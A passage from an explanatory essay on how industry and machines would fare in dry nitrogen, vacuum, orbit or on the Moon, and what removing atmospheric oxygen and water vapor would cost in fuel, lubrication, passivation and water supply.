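The first filling takes more. With nitrogen that contains 0.1 percent oxygen, and complete mixing, the owner needs

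$$V\ln\frac{20.9-0.1}{0.5-0.1} \approx 4V$$

or 400,000 cubic meters. This costs about $14,000 in electricity and takes the nitrogen plant around 40 days.

The capital costs below are rough assumptions rather than price quotes. Each year the owner sets aside 10 percent of the capital cost for interest and replacement. The cooling system removes one megawatt of heat through a closed water loop, because the factory can no longer ventilate with outside air.

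| Item | Outlay | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lining for walls, roof and floor (24,000 m² at $100) | $2.4 million | $240,000 |
| Airlocks | $1.0 million | $100,000 |
| Nitrogen plant | $0.5 million | $50,000 |
| Electricity for nitrogen | | $128,000 |
| Closed cooling system, with electricity | $0.5 million | $81,000 |
| Sensors, leak tests and repairs | | $100,000 |
| Total | $4.4 million | $699,000 |

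The upfront cost is $440 per square meter of floor, and the yearly cost is about $70 per square meter. If the machines inside are worth $100 million, the owner pays about $700,000 a year, or 0.7 percent of their value. If nitrogen cost 14 cents per cubic meter, the price derived from the Compressed Air Best Practices table, the total would be about $1.1 million. The nitrogen is already dry when it leaves the plant, so drying adds no cost as long as little inside gives off water.

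Dry air alone would be far cheaper. If there were no lining and outside air at 20 °C and 80 percent humidity leaked in at a tenth of the indoor volume per hour, lowering its humidity to 35 percent would mean removing about 1.9 tonnes of water a day. Ordinary refrigerating dehumidifiers, which remove 2 kilograms of water per kilowatt-hour, would use about $25,000 of electricity a year, and the equipment would cost perhaps $20,000. Waste heat from the robots would reduce the cost further.

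So the last $650,000 a year pays for removing oxygen from a building where cool steel already hardly rusts. Removing it would also slow the aging of plastics and oils and prevent fires, which may be worth the cost for some factories. The owner of an ordinary machine shop probably would not pay for it.

### Smaller volumes or larger ones

Larger enclosures cost less to line and leak more slowly for their size, because they have less wall per cubic meter. A cube 100 meters on a side has a tenth as much wall per cubic meter as a cube 10 meters on a side. Yet factories are not putting ever larger halls under strict control, so other factors must matter too.

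Chipmakers began to enclose wafers and machines separately about 30 years ago, so that the room around them could meet looser standards. Battery makers now want to do the same. Fraunhofer FFB's *Pioneering concepts for sustainable and economical battery cell production* predicts that small enclosures will move from pilot lines into series production from 2027. According to electrive, the spin-off Syvairo is developing a gas-tight box that carries electrodes from one enclosed machine to the next. Its developers say this could cut the energy cost of air conditioning by more than half.

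The shift to smaller enclosures is still mostly a plan. Rugerri and Neef, in *Mini- and Microenvironments in Battery Cell Production*, rate the technology as experimental to pilot stage. They found only 15 key patent applications, most of them for chipmaking, and about 40 scientific papers, four of them on batteries. There are still strong reasons to make the shift, because the driest air is expensive and most of a factory does not need it. A smaller enclosure also protects the product from moisture, dust and fumes from the rest of the factory.

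The low-oxygen warehouses are the main exception. They have to treat the whole building because a fire could start in any rack, but their requirements are mild. Where the limits are strict, as in chip carriers and printing chambers, the volumes are small.

Factories prefer small enclosures largely because these keep people outside the controlled volume. A machine industry would not have that reason, and might fill whole halls with nitrogen where today's owners would use separate boxes. It would still have to let in deliveries, remove heat, and deal with the solvents, oil vapor and acids that its own processes release and a sealed hall traps. It would probably still be cheaper to keep the hall moderately dry and use nitrogen only around the few parts that need it.

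## Would machines do better in a vacuum or in space?

A hall full of dry nitrogen already prevents nearly all atmospheric corrosion, so pumping out the nitrogen adds little protection. Factories pay for vacuum because some processes don't work in gas of any kind.

In ordinary air, a molecule travels about 70 nanometers before it hits another one. At a hundred-millionth of atmospheric pressure, it travels about 7 meters, farther than most machines are wide, so atoms that evaporate from a heated source can fly straight to the surface being coated. Electron microscopes and most electron-beam welders also work in vacuum, because open air would scatter their beams within a few centimeters. Hot titanium stays clean in a vacuum, and a fast flywheel loses little energy to drag. Removing oxygen and water vapor from Earth's air would provide almost none of these benefits, because the remaining nitrogen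 would still scatter electrons and slow flywheels.

Emptying a chamber takes little energy, with a minimum of about 0.03 kilowatt-hours per cubic meter. The walls are the expensive part because air presses on each square meter with the weight of about 10 tonnes. A flat factory roof measuring 100 by 100 meters would have to carry about 100,000 tonnes. This load is a good reason to keep vacuum chambers small, as chipmakers do.

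### Drexler's sealed boxes

The engineer K. Eric Drexler made the most ambitious case for vacuum manufacturing in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. He proposed factories with working parts a few nanometers across. These factories would build objects by placing molecules one reaction at a time. An arm would press a reactive group of atoms against a chosen spot on the product and leave it bonded there. Nanotechnology Now describes the intended product as a carbon lattice similar to diamond.

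The tips of such arms would bond with almost anything they touched. A stray oxygen or water molecule could ruin a tip or lodge in the product, whereas in a vacuum only the molecules the machine brings together can react. Nobody appears to have built such a factory. In a published debate with Drexler, the chemist Richard Smalley argued that mechanical arms could not control chemical reactions this precisely.

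Even if Drexler is right, the surroundings of these machines can be dirty. Merkle's *Casing an assembler* discusses assemblers, general-purpose machines of this kind that could also copy themselves. Most designs have a vacuum or a noble gas such as neon inside and a liquid containing raw materials and impurities outside. Merkle suggests separating the two with a graphite casing.

Such a casing needs little material. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* calculates that a tube with a radius of 500 nanometers can hold a vacuum against atmospheric pressure if its wall is 3.7 nanometers thick. To empty a box one micrometer on a side, the book proposes building 60,000 tiny rotors into the walls to catch gas molecules and carry them out. The box would start with about 25 million molecules of ordinary air, so each rotor would remove only about 400.

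Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, also ask whether the walls would contaminate the vacuum. They expect diamond to give off a negligible amount of vapor at room temperature. The interior they consider is 0.00054 cubic micrometers, so small that a perfect vacuum means less than one stray atom of wall material. They also describe a helium-filled version, in which equal pressure on both sides keeps the wall from flexing.

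An industry made up entirely of Drexler's machines would not need to change Earth's air, because it would make its own vacuum inside microscopic boxes.

### Films grown behind a steel disk

In the 1990s, NASA and the University of Houston tested whether the vacuum of space was good enough to justify going there. They wanted to grow thin semiconductor films by epitaxy, which the Space Vacuum Epitaxy Center describes as growing a crystalline film on a base that determines how the film's atoms line up. Beams of atoms typically add about one atomic layer a second. At a billionth of atmospheric pressure, stray gas molecules hit the film at least as fast. Good chambers on Earth reach pressures around 10,000 times lower, so roughly one stray molecule arrives for every 10,000 atoms of film, and most of the stray molecules bounce off.

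In low orbit, at an altitude of 300 kilometers, the air pressure is still about a ten-billionth of its sea-level value, or around a thousand times the pressure in a good vacuum chamber. To get a better vacuum, the project used the Wake Shield Facility, which NASA's *STS-69 Press Kit* (1995) describes as a stainless steel disk 12 feet (3.7 meters) across. The disk moved at about 8 kilometers a second, several times faster than the random motion of the gas atoms, so it swept the gas aside and few atoms could catch up to fill the space behind it.

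The disk flew on three Space Shuttle missions. On the first, in February 1994, hardware problems kept it attached to the Shuttle's robot arm, according to *Wake Shield Facility*. It flew free in September 1995 and November 1996. According to a description on the Cosmos Observatory site, the vacuum would be 1,000 to 10,000 times better than the best on Earth. After the second flight, project director Alex Ignatiev said the vacuum was nearly 100 times better than the levels at which chambers on Earth operate.

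The University of Houston reports that the first two flights produced gallium arsenide and aluminum gallium arsenide films of record purity. The project had gone from design to orbit in under five years for less than $15 million, which presumably excludes the cost of the Shuttle flights. The planners had intended four flights to test the feasibility of industrial production, but only three took place. No orbital film industry followed, so the extra purity was evidently not worth the cost of launch.

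A few companies have since returned to the idea. The Welsh company Space Forge launched a small test satellite in 2025 as a step toward growing semiconductor crystals in orbit. It promotes both the vacuum of space and weightlessness, which keeps the heavier and lighter parts of a melt from separating.

### What goes wrong without air

Two pieces of clean, bare metal can bond when they touch, because the atoms at the boundary attract each other just as the atoms inside each piece do. Engineers call this cold welding. It rarely happens in air, where oxide films keep the metals apart. In a vacuum, a film doesn't grow back after rubbing scrapes it off.

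The usual example is NASA's Galileo spacecraft, which tried to open its main antenna on April 11, 1991, on its way to Jupiter. The antenna was designed to unfold like an umbrella, but it never opened fully, as Johnson (1994) recounts in *The Galileo high gain antenna deployment anomaly*. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that engineers thought three of the 18 ribs were stuck. They switched the antenna's motor on and off 180 times in two and a half minutes to hammer the ribs loose, then repeated this 11 times. It didn't work, and Galileo had to send its data from Jupiter through a much weaker antenna.

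Stewart's NASA paper attributes the failure to cold welding and excessive friction in the pins and sockets that held the ribs. The trouble probably began when a truck carried the spacecraft from California to Florida. According to Spaceflight Now's *The Galileo trials*, thousands of kilometers of rough highway wore the lubricant off some of the pins, and nobody checked them afterward. Johnson is more cautious, describing "likely failure mechanisms", because nobody could inspect the antenna. On Earth, a technician could have freed the ribs by hand. Stewart notes that when an antenna on the Gamma Ray Observatory also failed to open in 1991, an astronaut freed it by shaking it.

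Designers can mostly avoid cold welding by pairing different metals and using hard coatings and the right lubricant. Ordinary oils and greases evaporate in a vacuum, so spacecraft use oils that hardly evaporate, or solids such as molybdenum disulfide, which lubricates better in a vacuum than in humid air.

Plastics, glues and paints also release gas in a vacuum, a process called outgassing. Much of this gas is water vapor, which can freeze on cold parts of a spacecraft. SciTechDaily describes engineers who had to free a stuck spacecraft segment and first suspected ice on the pin that held it. Other vapors leave a film on lenses and solar panels. In the standard screening test, engineers heat a material to 125 °C in a vacuum for a day and usually reject it if it loses more than 1 percent of its mass.

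Electrical equipment is most likely to spark in a partial vacuum. To start a spark, electrons need enough room between collisions to gain speed and enough collisions with gas molecules to knock more electrons loose. At sea level, a gap of 1 millimeter withstands about 4,000 volts. At a little under 1 percent of that pressure, it can break down at about 330 volts. In a high vacuum, it withstands tens of thousands of volts because electrons cross it without hitting anything. A satellite can pass through the dangerous pressure range during launch, and gas released by its materials can later bring part of it back into that range. The air on Mars is always close to the worst pressure for gaps of this size.

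### Getting rid of heat

A machine in space can lose heat only by radiating it or by throwing away hot material. The radiated power follows from the Stefan-Boltzmann law:

$$P = \varepsilon \sigma A T^4$$

Here *A* is the radiating area, *T* is its temperature in kelvins and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity ε is the fraction of a perfect radiator's output that the surface emits at the same temperature, about 0.9 for a good white coating.

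At 60 °C, or 333 kelvins, each square meter of radiator surface emits about 630 watts. Radiating one megawatt therefore takes 1,590 square meters of surface, or a flat panel of 795 square meters that radiates from both sides, about the area of three tennis courts. The panel would need to be 630 square meters at 80 °C and 1,210 at 27 °C. These figures assume that the panel stays edge-on to the Sun. In low orbit, infrared radiation from Earth increases the required area by about a tenth.

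How well a radiator cools a machine in space depends mainly on how hot the radiator can run. Computer chips don't tolerate much heat, so they are harder to cool than furnaces, where a surface at 800 °C radiates about 68 kilowatts per square meter. The temperature of the sky matters little. The Next Web reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has described cooling as a matter of pointing a radiator away from the Sun, toward a sky at three kelvins. A sky at 100 kelvins would work almost as well for a panel at 60 °C, because it would radiate less than 1 percent as much heat to the panel as the panel emits.

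The astrophysicist Adam Becker objects that a vacuum holds heat in like a thermos, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Will SpaceX's AI Data Centres Work In Space?*, but his objection doesn't rule out SpaceX's design for its first AI satellite. The article says the satellite's computers draw 175 kilowatts on average and 250 at peak, and that it has 160 square meters of radiator. If both sides radiate, the panels must run at about 50 °C on average and 80 °C at peak. Liquid-cooled electronics can work with radiators that hot.

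The main problem with shedding heat in space is weight. Assuming a radiator and its coolant weigh 5 kilograms per square meter, shedding one megawatt of heat takes 4 tonnes of them. Launching that costs about $14 million at $3,600 a kilogram, or $0.8 million at $200. Even the lower figure is slightly more than the cost Microsoft's disk study gave for all the equipment needed to cool a megawatt of computers with outside air.

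### Oxygen and radiation in low orbit

A machine in low orbit is still exposed to oxygen. Ultraviolet light splits oxygen molecules in the upper atmosphere into single atoms, which are far more reactive than the molecules. A satellite hits these atoms at nearly 8 kilometers a second, hard enough to break chemical bonds in plastic. At the altitude of the International Space Station, about 400 kilometers, this can remove about 60 µm a year from the front of an unprotected sheet of polyimide, the amber film that wraps many spacecraft. That is faster than steel rusts in a typical town. Thin coatings of glass protect the plastic, and there is much less atomic oxygen above 600 kilometers.

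Radiation is harder to keep out. For *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) tested one of Google's AI processors, a tensor processing unit (TPU), in a proton beam. Behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimeters of aluminum, they expect a dose of about 150 rads a year in orbit, or 750 over a five-year mission. The chip's memory first showed irregularities at 2,000 rads. The radiation caused no permanent failures up to 15,000 rads, the highest dose tested.

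Temporary errors are more of a concern. The chip silently produced a wrong result about once per 17 rads, which would be about nine times a year in orbit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider this probably acceptable for answering queries, where a chip giving one answer a second would get about one in 3 million wrong. But training a model uses thousands of chips on a single calculation for weeks, and a cluster of 10,000 would make a silent error about every six minutes. The researchers say the effect on training needs more study.

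A computer in orbit thus escapes rust and humidity but suffers damage that rarely occurs in a building. Technicians on Earth replace failed processors by hand, but they can't reach a computer in orbit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest that the simplest alternative is to launch spares.

### Why companies want computers in orbit

Companies have begun to test orbital computing anyway. Google's prototype for Project Suncatcher, its plan for clusters of solar-powered AI satellites, reached orbit on a SpaceX rocket on October 1, 2026 (Beals, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*, 2026). The prototype carries four TPUs and generates up to one kilowatt. It can use only one chip at a time, for about 20 minutes at a stretch (The Vanguard USA, *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit*, 2026). By the end of October it had run a small language model and sent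 back a haiku. Google plans to launch two linked satellites in 2027.

SpaceX's plans are much larger. On November 25, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorized it to launch up to a million data center satellites, a network called Starmind. Each would be 70 to 75 meters long (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). The first must be working by November 2033 and all million by 2040. So far, the FCC has accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding space debris only for altitudes below 600 kilometers, and four of the six planned groups of orbits are higher. Head Topics' *FCC Authorizes SpaceX to Deploy Up to 1 Million Starmind Data Center* (2026) notes that only about 17,000 satellites are in space today, and that operators sometimes request more than they intend to launch.

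The startup Starcloud has run an Nvidia H100 processor in orbit and applied to launch up to 88,000 satellites. Newcomer's *The New Space Race* reports that investors value the company at $2.3 billion, and that a competitor, Cowboy Space, is designing a rocket to carry five racks of AI processors. Blue Origin has filed plans for 51,600 satellites, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026).

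The main reason these companies and their supporters give is sunlight. A solar panel in the right orbit receives up to eight times as much energy in a year as one at middle latitudes on Earth, according to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, who also hope to use less land and water. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a filing to the FCC, cites solar energy, cooling by radiation and less disruption of land. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) adds that orbital data centers would need no new power plants or transmission lines on Earth. Another reason is speed, since large new data centers in the United States and Europe wait five to eight years for a grid connection, according to Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure*.

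These reasons do not include dry surroundings or the absence of oxygen. Companies raising money or applying for a license have a strong incentive to mention every advantage they can think of, so they probably consider this one negligible.

By the estimate given earlier for AI servers, preventing the failures caused by air and moisture would save about $140,000 a year per megawatt, or $140 a year per kilowatt. Launching the power supply alone costs much more than that.

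### The price of a kilowatt in orbit

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare the cost of launching a satellite with the cost of electricity on the ground. For a satellite of mass *m* that generates power *P* for *T* years, at a launch price of *ℓ* per kilogram, each kilowatt costs

$$c = \frac{m\,\ell}{P\,T}$$

per year. They use a recent Starlink communications satellite, which weighs 575 kilograms, generates an estimated 28 kilowatts and lasts five years. At $3,600 a kilogram, their figure for launches today, the result is about $14,700 per kilowatt per year. At $200 a kilogram it is about $810. American data centers pay $570 to $3,000 for the same amount of electricity.

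The $140 saved by avoiding air and moisture is therefore about 1 percent of the launch cost at today's price, and about a sixth of the $810 launch cost at $200 a kilogram. This comparison favors orbit because it leaves out the cost of building the satellite. But Starlink satellites are not optimized for computing, and a lighter design would lower the cost. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) quotes Musk as expecting 100 kilowatts of computing per ton, about twice what the Starlink satellite generates per ton.

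Estimates of today's launch price vary. The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* gives $1,500 to $2,900 a kilogram. To project future prices, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume that the price keeps falling by 20 percent each time the total mass launched doubles, as SpaceX's has so far:

$$\ell = \ell_0\left(\frac{M}{M_0}\right)^{\log_2 0.8}$$

The calculation starts from $1,800 a kilogram, the launch price when SpaceX introduced its Falcon Heavy rocket. The company had launched about 400 tonnes in total by then. For the price to fall to $200 a kilogram, that total would have to double nearly ten times, to about 370,000 tonnes. Starship, the large reusable rocket that SpaceX is developing, would have to fly about 1,800 times, or 180 times a year for a decade. It has never flown more than five times in a year, according to Cybernews' *Google AI chips in space face a launch cost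 test* (2026).

Musk is far more optimistic. *The heart of Starmind* reports that he is aiming for 30 Starship launches a day by 2030, although SpaceX's record for all its rockets is 165 orbital flights in a year. In January 2026 he said that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two or three years. SpaceX's prospectus, which Reuters saw in April, warns investors that orbital computing and industry on the Moon "may not achieve commercial viability". Companies list even unlikely risks in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is only weak evidence against the plan.

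Space Insider estimates that launching one processor costs about $74,000 on a Falcon 9 rocket and would cost $1,600 at SpaceX's long-term target price for Starship. Many AI processors cost less than $74,000 to buy. At $1,600, launch would be a minor expense and orbital computing might be competitive, but because of the sunlight rather than the vacuum.

### Factories on the Moon

The Moon has a better vacuum than low orbit and almost no atomic oxygen. It also has raw materials, which would otherwise have to come from Earth by rocket. Musk has proposed building AI satellites there and launching them with an electromagnetic catapult. The lack of air helps this plan greatly, because a satellite leaving the ground at high speed would meet no drag. Escaping the Moon requires a speed of about 2.4 kilometers a second, which takes 0.8 kilowatt-hours of energy per kilogram. Anything launched this way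 from Earth would have to push through thick air at over 11 kilometers a second to escape, and a pure nitrogen atmosphere would hardly make that easier.

Blue Origin has made solar cells from imitation lunar soil. It melts the soil and passes an electric current through it, which separates out silicon, iron and aluminum. The process also releases oxygen, which makes up more than 40 percent of the soil by weight. A lunar industry would probably keep the oxygen, because rockets need it to burn their fuel.

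No one has built a factory on the Moon yet. Its builders would have to send the first machines from Earth and protect their bearings from lunar dust, which is sharp because no wind or rain has worn it smooth. Night lasts about two weeks at most sites, so solar-powered machines would have to shut down, store a great deal of energy, or crowd onto the few ridges near the poles that get sunlight most of the year.

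## What would industry lose if the air had no oxygen or water vapor?

Nearly every machine that burns fuel would stop. Engines, boilers and furnaces take their oxygen from the surrounding air, and the remaining nitrogen and argon would not keep a flame alight. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at over 600 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules), 86 percent of it from fossil fuels. *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025* (Evans and Nam, 2026) reports that electricity makes up only about 22 percent of the energy that reaches final users, and power stations burn fuel to generate more than half of that electricity.

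### Fire uses more oxygen than fuel

Natural gas is mostly methane, which burns as

$$\mathrm{CH_4 + 2O_2 \rightarrow CO_2 + 2H_2O}$$

so 16 grams of methane use up 64 grams of oxygen. Other fuels also need more oxygen than their own weight:

| Fuel | Oxygen per kg of fuel | Heat per kg of fuel | Heat per kg of oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal (as pure carbon) | 2.7 kg | 33 MJ | 12 MJ |
| Oil products | 3.4 kg | 43 MJ | 13 MJ |
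| Methane | 4.0 kg | 50 MJ | 13 MJ |
| Hydrogen | 8.0 kg | 120 MJ | 15 MJ |

According to the Energy Institute, energy use released 35.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. That gas contains 26 billion tonnes of oxygen. Burning the hydrogen in oil and gas also uses oxygen, which brings the total to roughly 37 billion tonnes, more than twice the weight of the fuel.

Without oxygen in the air, vehicles that burn fuel would have to carry their own, as rockets do. A long-haul jet that takes off with 100 tonnes of kerosene would need another 340 tonnes of oxygen, about as much as a large airliner weighs fully loaded. But kerosene and oxygen together hold around ten times as much energy per kilogram as today's batteries, so short flights might still use kerosene.

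To burn fuel, industry would need another source of oxygen, most obviously water. Splitting water takes at least 15 megajoules of electricity per kilogram of oxygen, and real equipment uses about 22. Burning coal, oil or gas with that kilogram releases only 12 or 13 megajoules of heat. Splitting water also yields hydrogen, but burning the hydrogen would use up all the oxygen. Fossil fuels would therefore no longer be a net source of energy. Industry could instead store some oxygen before removing the rest, but burning fossil fuels at the present rate would use about 32 cubic kilometers of liquid oxygen a year.

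### What the fuel is worth

MarketScale, a business news outlet, puts the 2025 fossil fuel supply at 201 exajoules of oil, 166 of coal and 151 of gas. If oil costs $70 a barrel, coal $4 per gigajoule and gas $6 per gigajoule, the world's fuel costs about $4.2 trillion a year. By the most generous estimate, ending atmospheric corrosion would save $2.0 trillion in direct costs, or $4.0 trillion including indirect costs.

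The loss is what it would cost to do the same work another way, minus what industry now spends on fuel. Evans and Nam note that about two-thirds of primary energy escapes as heat before it does anything useful. If that holds for fossil fuels, their useful output is about 170 exajoules, or 48,000 terawatt-hours. The same amount of electricity would cost $3.4 trillion at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is less than the fuel costs. But the owners would also have to replace their engines, boilers and furnaces. If electricity and new equipment together cost 50% more than the fuel does now, the extra $2.1 trillion a year would cancel the direct saving on corrosion.

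The switch would also take time. Solar panels generated 8.7 percent of the world's electricity in 2025, and 48,000 terawatt-hours is about 17 times that amount. Solar output grew by 30 percent that year, and at that pace it would take about eleven years to add another 48,000 terawatt-hours.

A machine industry that had already mostly stopped burning fuel would lose far less. Solar power and nuclear fission need no oxygen, and the steam that drives a nuclear plant's turbines circulates in closed pipes. Electric arcs and induction coils can melt metal in nitrogen. If only a twentieth of today's fuel use remained, that fuel would cost about $0.2 trillion a year, and going without it would probably cost something of that order.

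Such an industry might even generate more power from the same solar panels. Without water vapor there would be no clouds, so about a third more sunlight would reach the ground, averaged over the planet. Dust would offset some of that gain, because no rain would wash the panels.

The value of keeping oxygen as an oxidizer thus depends mostly on when it would be removed. Removing it today would shut down most of the energy system, along with the mines and factories needed for the removal. A superintelligence of the kind Tegmark imagines would presumably finish electrifying its industry first.

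### Scratches that do not heal

Passivation would suffer too, because the oxide films on stainless steel, aluminum and titanium need one of the two gases to grow back after a scratch. The film on stainless steel is a chromium-rich oxide a few nanometers thick. Aluminum can take the oxygen for its film from water:

$$\mathrm{2Al + 3H_2O \rightarrow Al_2O_3 + 3H_2}$$

The repair begins almost instantly but takes an hour or more to finish, although Euro Inox's *The self-repair mechanism of stainless steel* describes it as instantaneous. In *Reconstruction of the Passive Layer of AISI 304 and 316 Steel*, Charazińska, Sikora and colleagues (2024) cut tiny grooves in two common stainless steels with a diamond-coated needle and tracked their depth for a day in ordinary room air. The grooves grew shallower as the film returned, fastest at first, and stopped changing after one to three hours. An earlier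 study they cite found that the repair starts within a few tenths of a second.

Stainless steel can regrow its protective film without oxygen gas if there is water. *Activation and Repassivation of Stainless Steels in Artificial Brines* reports scratch tests in salt water with the dissolved oxygen removed. The film mostly recovered within about 100 seconds, as long as the water was not too acidic.

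Without oxygen and water vapor, a scratch on a dry machine would stay bare. This would hardly matter for corrosion, because the gases that repair the oxide film are also the ones that attack the metal underneath. But acid in a stainless steel tank can still attack the metal, and in some acids the film lasts only if there is dissolved oxygen. With those acids, the owner would have to add an oxidizing chemical or choose another alloy.

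The bigger concern is that parts that rub together could cold-weld without their oxide films. Such parts might also wear more in nitrogen, and some experiments have found that they do. *The Lubricity of Gases* (Zhang, Wong and Spikes, 2024) cites several in which a little oxygen greatly reduced the wear of steel in vacuum or inert gas.

Their own experiment, however, found more wear with oxygen than without it. They rubbed a hard steel ball against a steel disk 50 times a second for 75 minutes, without oil, in a sealed chamber filled with one gas at a time. In nitrogen, argon and hydrogen, the worn spot on the ball was 0.5 to 0.6 millimeters wide. In dry air and in pure oxygen, it was more than a millimeter wide. The volume lost from a ball rises with the fourth power of that width, so the ball lost roughly ten times as much metal in air. The likely reason is that oxygen turned the surface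 into loose oxide, which the next stroke scraped away, whereas in nitrogen the metal fragments stayed stuck to the surfaces. Friction was high with or without oxygen.

Results for other metals are just as mixed. Raumel, Dencker and Wurz (2021) found that oxidation was the main cause of wear in aluminum, copper and titanium, and that removing the oxygen suppressed it. *In Situ XPS Analysis of Tribo-chemical Behavior in Titanium Alloy* (Long, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which titanium wore less in vacuum than in air at low sliding speeds but more at high speeds, where a compact oxide layer protects it in air. Whether oxygen helps seems to depend on the metal, its hardness, the load and the speed.

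Films also need very little oxygen to form. Zhang, Wong and Spikes note that iron starts to oxidize quickly at room temperature even when a gas contains less than one part per million of oxygen. Air contains about 209,000. Removing 99.9 percent of the oxygen could nearly end the rusting of wet steel and still leave two hundred times what the films need.

### Oil lasts longer in nitrogen

Most moving parts run in oil or grease and would mainly benefit from the loss of oxygen. In *Lubricant inerting* (2025), Zhang, Leung and colleagues ran hot oils in a friction tester and found that the oils almost stopped degrading in nitrogen. Even with 2 percent oxygen, they degraded much more slowly than in air. Some of the phosphorus compounds added to reduce wear worked less well in nitrogen, but others worked better, and the additives that reduce friction worked at least as well as in air. Oil companies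 would therefore have to reformulate some products.

Hugh Spikes, who worked on both studies, says in McGuire (2025), *Lubricant inerting: An idea whose time has come again?*, that oil can last 20 times as long at 1 percent oxygen as in air. NASA looked at filling the oil systems of supersonic aircraft with nitrogen in the 1960s but gave up in 1969 because so much nitrogen leaked past the seals that the aircraft would have needed tanks of it. The leaks would not matter in an atmosphere of nitrogen, but a filter about the size of a desktop computer can now take nearly pure nitrogen from ordinary air, which solves the same problem for individual gearboxes.

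### The bombers' generators

Graphite is the best-known machine material that needs moisture. Many motors and generators pass current to their spinning parts through brushes, blocks of carbon (often graphite) that press on a rotating metal surface. Graphite is slippery enough that a brush normally lasts for months or years.

Early in the Second World War, bombers began to fly above 20,000 feet (about 6,100 meters), and their generator brushes crumbled to dust. *The effect of variable high-altitude humidity on the wear of nondusting brushes* (Moberly and Johnson, 1959) reports that some wore out completely on flights as short as one hour. Engineers had seen the same problem in milder form before 1935, when brushes in the American Midwest wore out too soon in cold winters. Tests in simulated high-altitude air showed that the cause was low humidity. At −25 °C, a typical temperature at 20,000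 feet, air can hold only about a thirtieth of the water vapor it can hold at 20 °C.

R. H. Savage, a researcher at General Electric, concluded that graphite is not a good lubricant by itself. In his explanation, a film of water a few molecules thick sticks to its surface and lubricates it. He thought the water also keeps the reactive carbon atoms at the edges of graphite's flat sheets from bonding to whatever they touch. Most people had explained graphite's slipperiness by its structure, in which the sheets supposedly slide over each other like playing cards, but that explanation implies that humidity should make no difference.

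X-ray measurements show the same spacing between graphite's sheets in damp and dry air, which contradicts later researchers' proposal that water slips between the sheets and pushes them apart. Morstein, Klemenz and colleagues (2022), in *Humidity-dependent lubrication of highly loaded contacts by graphite*, pressed a steel ball against a graphite coating at about the pressure found in a heavily loaded bearing. The coating wore about ten times as fast below 5 percent relative humidity as at moderate humidity, and it also wore quickly above about 45 percent. They found that rubbing turns the ordered crystals into a jumble of carbon layers, on which Savage's water film still works.

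Sun, Leiner and colleagues, in *Atmospheric water and graphite lubrication*, also place the water on the surface, but in their account it eases sliding by disrupting the fit between carbon sheets. Two dry sheets fit into each other like the bottoms of two egg cartons, so all their atoms resist sliding at once. In the simulations, a thin layer of water lowers the barrier to sliding by 70 percent, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Why does graphite need water to be a lubricant?* (2026). For water to get between the sheets inside the graphite, the forces holding them together would have to fall by over 80 percent, but near the surface they are only about 6 percent weaker than deep inside.

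Engineers found a way to prevent the rapid brush wear long before anyone settled the theory behind it. Elsey (1945), in *Treatment of High-Altitude Brushes by Application of Metallic Halides*, reported that treatment with certain metal salts prevented this wear in every grade of carbon brush. Other vapors can also replace water. Marsden and Savage (1948), in *Effects of silicone vapor on brush wear*, describe cold test chambers where the brushes did not fail because solvent from fresh paint on the walls was lubricating them.

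The episode shows that dry air can destroy a machine within hours in a way its designers did not foresee, though the fix took only a few years and a cheap chemical. Most robots now have brushless motors, but many wind turbines still use brushes. Changing the whole atmosphere would affect every machine with such a hidden dependence at the same time, so a careful owner would first test each type of machine in dry nitrogen and also check for static charge.

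### Oxygen as a raw material

Steelmakers use oxygen in two steps. Blast furnaces burn coke in hot air to turn ore into liquid iron, which contains about 4 percent carbon. Workers then blow pure oxygen onto the iron in a second vessel to burn out most of the carbon. This step takes about 75 kilograms of oxygen per tonne of steel, and the world makes roughly 1.3 billion tonnes of steel a year this way. Chemical plants also need oxygen to make sulfuric acid, nitric acid and the starting materials of many plastics.

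Splitting water takes about 6,250 kilowatt-hours of electricity per tonne of oxygen, over twelve times as much as distilling air. Each tonne of steel, which sells for around $700, would need about 470 kilowatt-hours, or $33 at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Across 1.3 billion tonnes, that comes to $43 billion a year.

Even this cost could disappear, because iron ore is itself largely oxygen. If industry melts the ore and passes a current through it, the result is

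$$\mathrm{2Fe_2O_3 \rightarrow 4Fe + 3O_2}$$

Each tonne of iron made this way releases 430 kilograms of oxygen, nearly six times what the second vessel uses. If the air had to stay free of oxygen, keeping this oxygen contained would be harder than finding a use for it.

### Rain, rivers and waste heat

The water cycle supplies industry with free fresh water. Sunlight evaporates seawater, leaving the salt behind, and lifts the vapor high enough to fall as rain far inland. If the air stayed dry, no rain or snow would fall and the rivers would dwindle. Industry could use groundwater and old ice for a while.

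After that it would have to desalinate seawater, which uses about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic meter and costs a total of perhaps 60 cents per cubic meter. Industry and power stations now withdraw very roughly 600 cubic kilometers of fresh water a year, so replacing it all would cost about $360 billion a year. Pumping the water up to a site 1,000 meters above the sea takes at least another 2.7 kilowatt-hours per cubic meter. A machine industry could reduce these costs considerably by recycling its water, cooling coastal plants with seawater and moving the factories that use the most water to the shore. It would also have no farms, which take about 70 percent of the fresh water that people withdraw today.

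Hydropower would end when the rivers dried up. It supplied 2.7 percent of the world's energy in 2025, according to MarketScale. That is about 4,500 terawatt-hours, worth $315 billion at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Other power stations could replace the electricity, but reservoirs also store energy for use at night, which would be especially important to an industry that ran mainly on solar panels.

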